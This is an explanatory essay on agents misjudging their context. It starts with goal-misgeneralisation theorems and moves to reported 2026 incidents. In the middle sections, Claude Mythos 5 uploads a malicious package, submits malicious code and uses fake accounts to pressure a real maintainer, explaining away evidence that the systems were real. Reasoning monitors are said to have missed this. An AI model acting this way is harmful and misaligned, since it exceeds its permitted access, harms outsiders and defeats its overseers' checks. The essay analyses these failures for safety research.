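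Their first theorem generalises this. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the two goals, and ε the shortfall allowed in training. If α is no larger than ε, some policy performs well enough to pass training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. Its average loss in deployment is more than β·C, where β is the share of deployment levels that separate the goals, and C is a loss in return that pursuing the proxy can exceed on each of those levels.

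Minimax regret removes this possibility. An adversary that looks for the highest regret will keep moving the cheese out of the corner as long as the mouse ignores the cheese. Since the mouse can see the whole maze, an ideal policy has zero regret in every maze. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that ideal therefore loses at most ε in any maze, which is the second theorem. When part of the context is hidden, even the best policy may have some regret, which loosens the bound.

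Training for the worst-case return doesn't offer the same protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can fail when even a perfect agent gets little return on some levels. Such a level has the same effect as the disconnected motor in the vehicle example.

In experiments with randomly generated grid worlds, agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy goal. Methods that choose levels by regret were more robust, especially the more advanced ones, but they didn't always find a minimax-regret policy.

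The designers don't need to know the proxy goal in advance, but their simulator must be able to produce levels that separate it from the true goal, and the reward must be correct in those levels. If the simulator can place the coin only at the end of the level, the adversary can't create such levels. For these cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to methods that let an agent notice an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert, so the agent again depends on detection.

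### Evidence that an agent explained away

A language-model agent works through a long task by writing out its reasoning, calling software tools and reading the results. The record of these steps gives it evidence about its context, as the velocity readings do for the driver. In 2026, several such agents had to work out whether the computer systems they could reach were part of an exercise or belonged to real outsiders.

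*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

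Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognised the real internet. It showed each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions, attributed the results to the simulation for 72%, and didn't address whether the system was real for the other 27%.

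The instructions at first gave the model good reason to expect a simulation. But as the evidence against this kept growing, the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the recording at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged it in up to 88% of answers, but by action 250 of about 1,880, it did so in about 15%. A driver who has settled on c = 1 and dismisses every later error as noise would fail in a similar way.

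The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, investigated another incident with the same model. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in July and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

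*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full technical report, examines the arguments that the model gave for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

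The errors were one-sided, whereas random noise would have produced errors in both directions. This suggests that the model was biased towards the conclusion that allowed it to continue with its task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this bias "motivated reasoning", though they acknowledge that the motivation behind it is difficult to analyse.

### Recognising the context without acting on it

Better recognition might not have kept the model from acting outside its permitted environment. Anthropic reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload and added signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning included the possibility that the systems were real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%.

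Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulated replay of the other incident. During long tasks, the model periodically receives a summary of its own earlier work. They added to this summary up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. With about four statements added, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every observed run. When they added a section that explicitly ruled out the attack, the model continued it in three of 25 runs.

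Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where their own answers indicated that an attack would cause harm. The result depends somewhat on the question, because this gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real.

In Anthropic's investigation, one unambiguous line in the latest tool result, stating that the host was on the public internet, did stop every attempt to upload the package by the original route. In 22% of runs, though, the model looked for a simulated way to upload it. The position of a message may explain part of the difference between the two investigations. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it received, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The summary in the other experiment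 came before a long series of actions, so its effect may have faded in the same way. The messages also differed in content, so position is only a plausible explanation.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognised that its target was a real company. It attacked anyway, because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model was much less likely to proceed. It had recognised that the target was real but not that it lacked permission to attack, which is a separate part of the context.

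Reinforcement learning agents can have a similar problem. A policy may have access to its remaining cost budget and still exceed it, and the standard version of the shield by Kwon and colleagues only discourages this. Suppose the policy gives one action a probability of 0.9 and its only alternative 0.1, and the shield predicts that the first will exceed the budget by 2 units. The shield reduces that action's weight, but the agent still chooses it about 55% of the time. A stricter version removes the action, but it is more sensitive to errors in the predicted cost. If every action's predicted cost is too high, it picks the action with the lowest.

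A separate check also needs its own evidence about the context. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or reckless behaviour, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Kwon and colleagues' shield could have a related weakness, because it shares an encoder with the policy and may make the same mistakes about the context. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A rule that allows contact only with listed systems would be simpler, because it does not require determining whether the other systems are real.

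### Where the comparison with small control tasks is weak

The vehicle's context is a number, and an experimenter can read the driver's estimate of it, change that estimate and observe the effect. Nobody can directly read a language model's estimate of whether a system is real. Investigators rely on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what drives its actions. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

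The incentives also differ. An accurate estimate of c always helps the driver stop the vehicle, but a model trying to complete a cybersecurity exercise has to give up a promising route if it concludes that the target is real. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours task completion in such cases, but their evidence is indirect. Anthropic examined its training data and found no single root cause.

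These contexts also have the same dynamics. A real server and a good imitation return the same response to the same command, so a detector based on prediction errors could flag neither. They differ in who would suffer the consequences, and the agent may never observe that difference.

Finally, the replays began with a history in which the model was already pursuing its plan. This may have made it more likely to continue, regardless of what it had recognised. The control experiments usually start a new episode with no such history.

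### How to test whether recognition makes behaviour safer

For control tasks, researchers could run the same disturbances with the same fallback under four conditions: no alarm, a perfect alarm at the onset, the real detector, and random alarms as frequent as the detector's. The perfect alarm would show the most that recognition could achieve. The random alarms would show how much of the benefit comes merely from stopping more often.

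Suppose one vehicle trip in 1,000 has a dangerous motor. The detector stops 95% of dangerous trips and 2% of normal ones, and every stop costs 1. These are the total costs of 1,000 trips:

| Alarm | If an accident costs 100 | If an accident costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 |
| Real detector | 26 | 21 |
| Random, equally frequent | 119 | 31 |

The same detector is well worth having in the first case but worse than no detector in the second, and AUROC alone would not show this difference. It also would not show the effect of late alarms. If half of the detector's correct alarms came too late to prevent the accident, its cost in the first case would rise from 26 to about 73.

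An isolated test of language-model agents could separately vary whether the evidence points to a real target and whether the agent has permission to attack it. Testers would record what the agent says about each, what it does, and how often it abandons permitted work. They would then repeat each case with an independent check on the agent's actions. If the correct context changed the agent's answers but not its actions, the agent would be failing to act on what it recognised. If the check prevented harm even when the answers were wrong, safety would not depend on the agent's own recognition.

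But such a test has to be convincing, because agents can also recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. The newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test much more often, so the investigators couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs and correctly stated in 89% that its tool results were fabricated.

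Records of real work avoid this problem but don't provide a controlled comparison. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and found no further incidents as severe as the four it had reported. Such a search can't show whether an agent caused no harm because it recognised its context or because it never had the opportunity.
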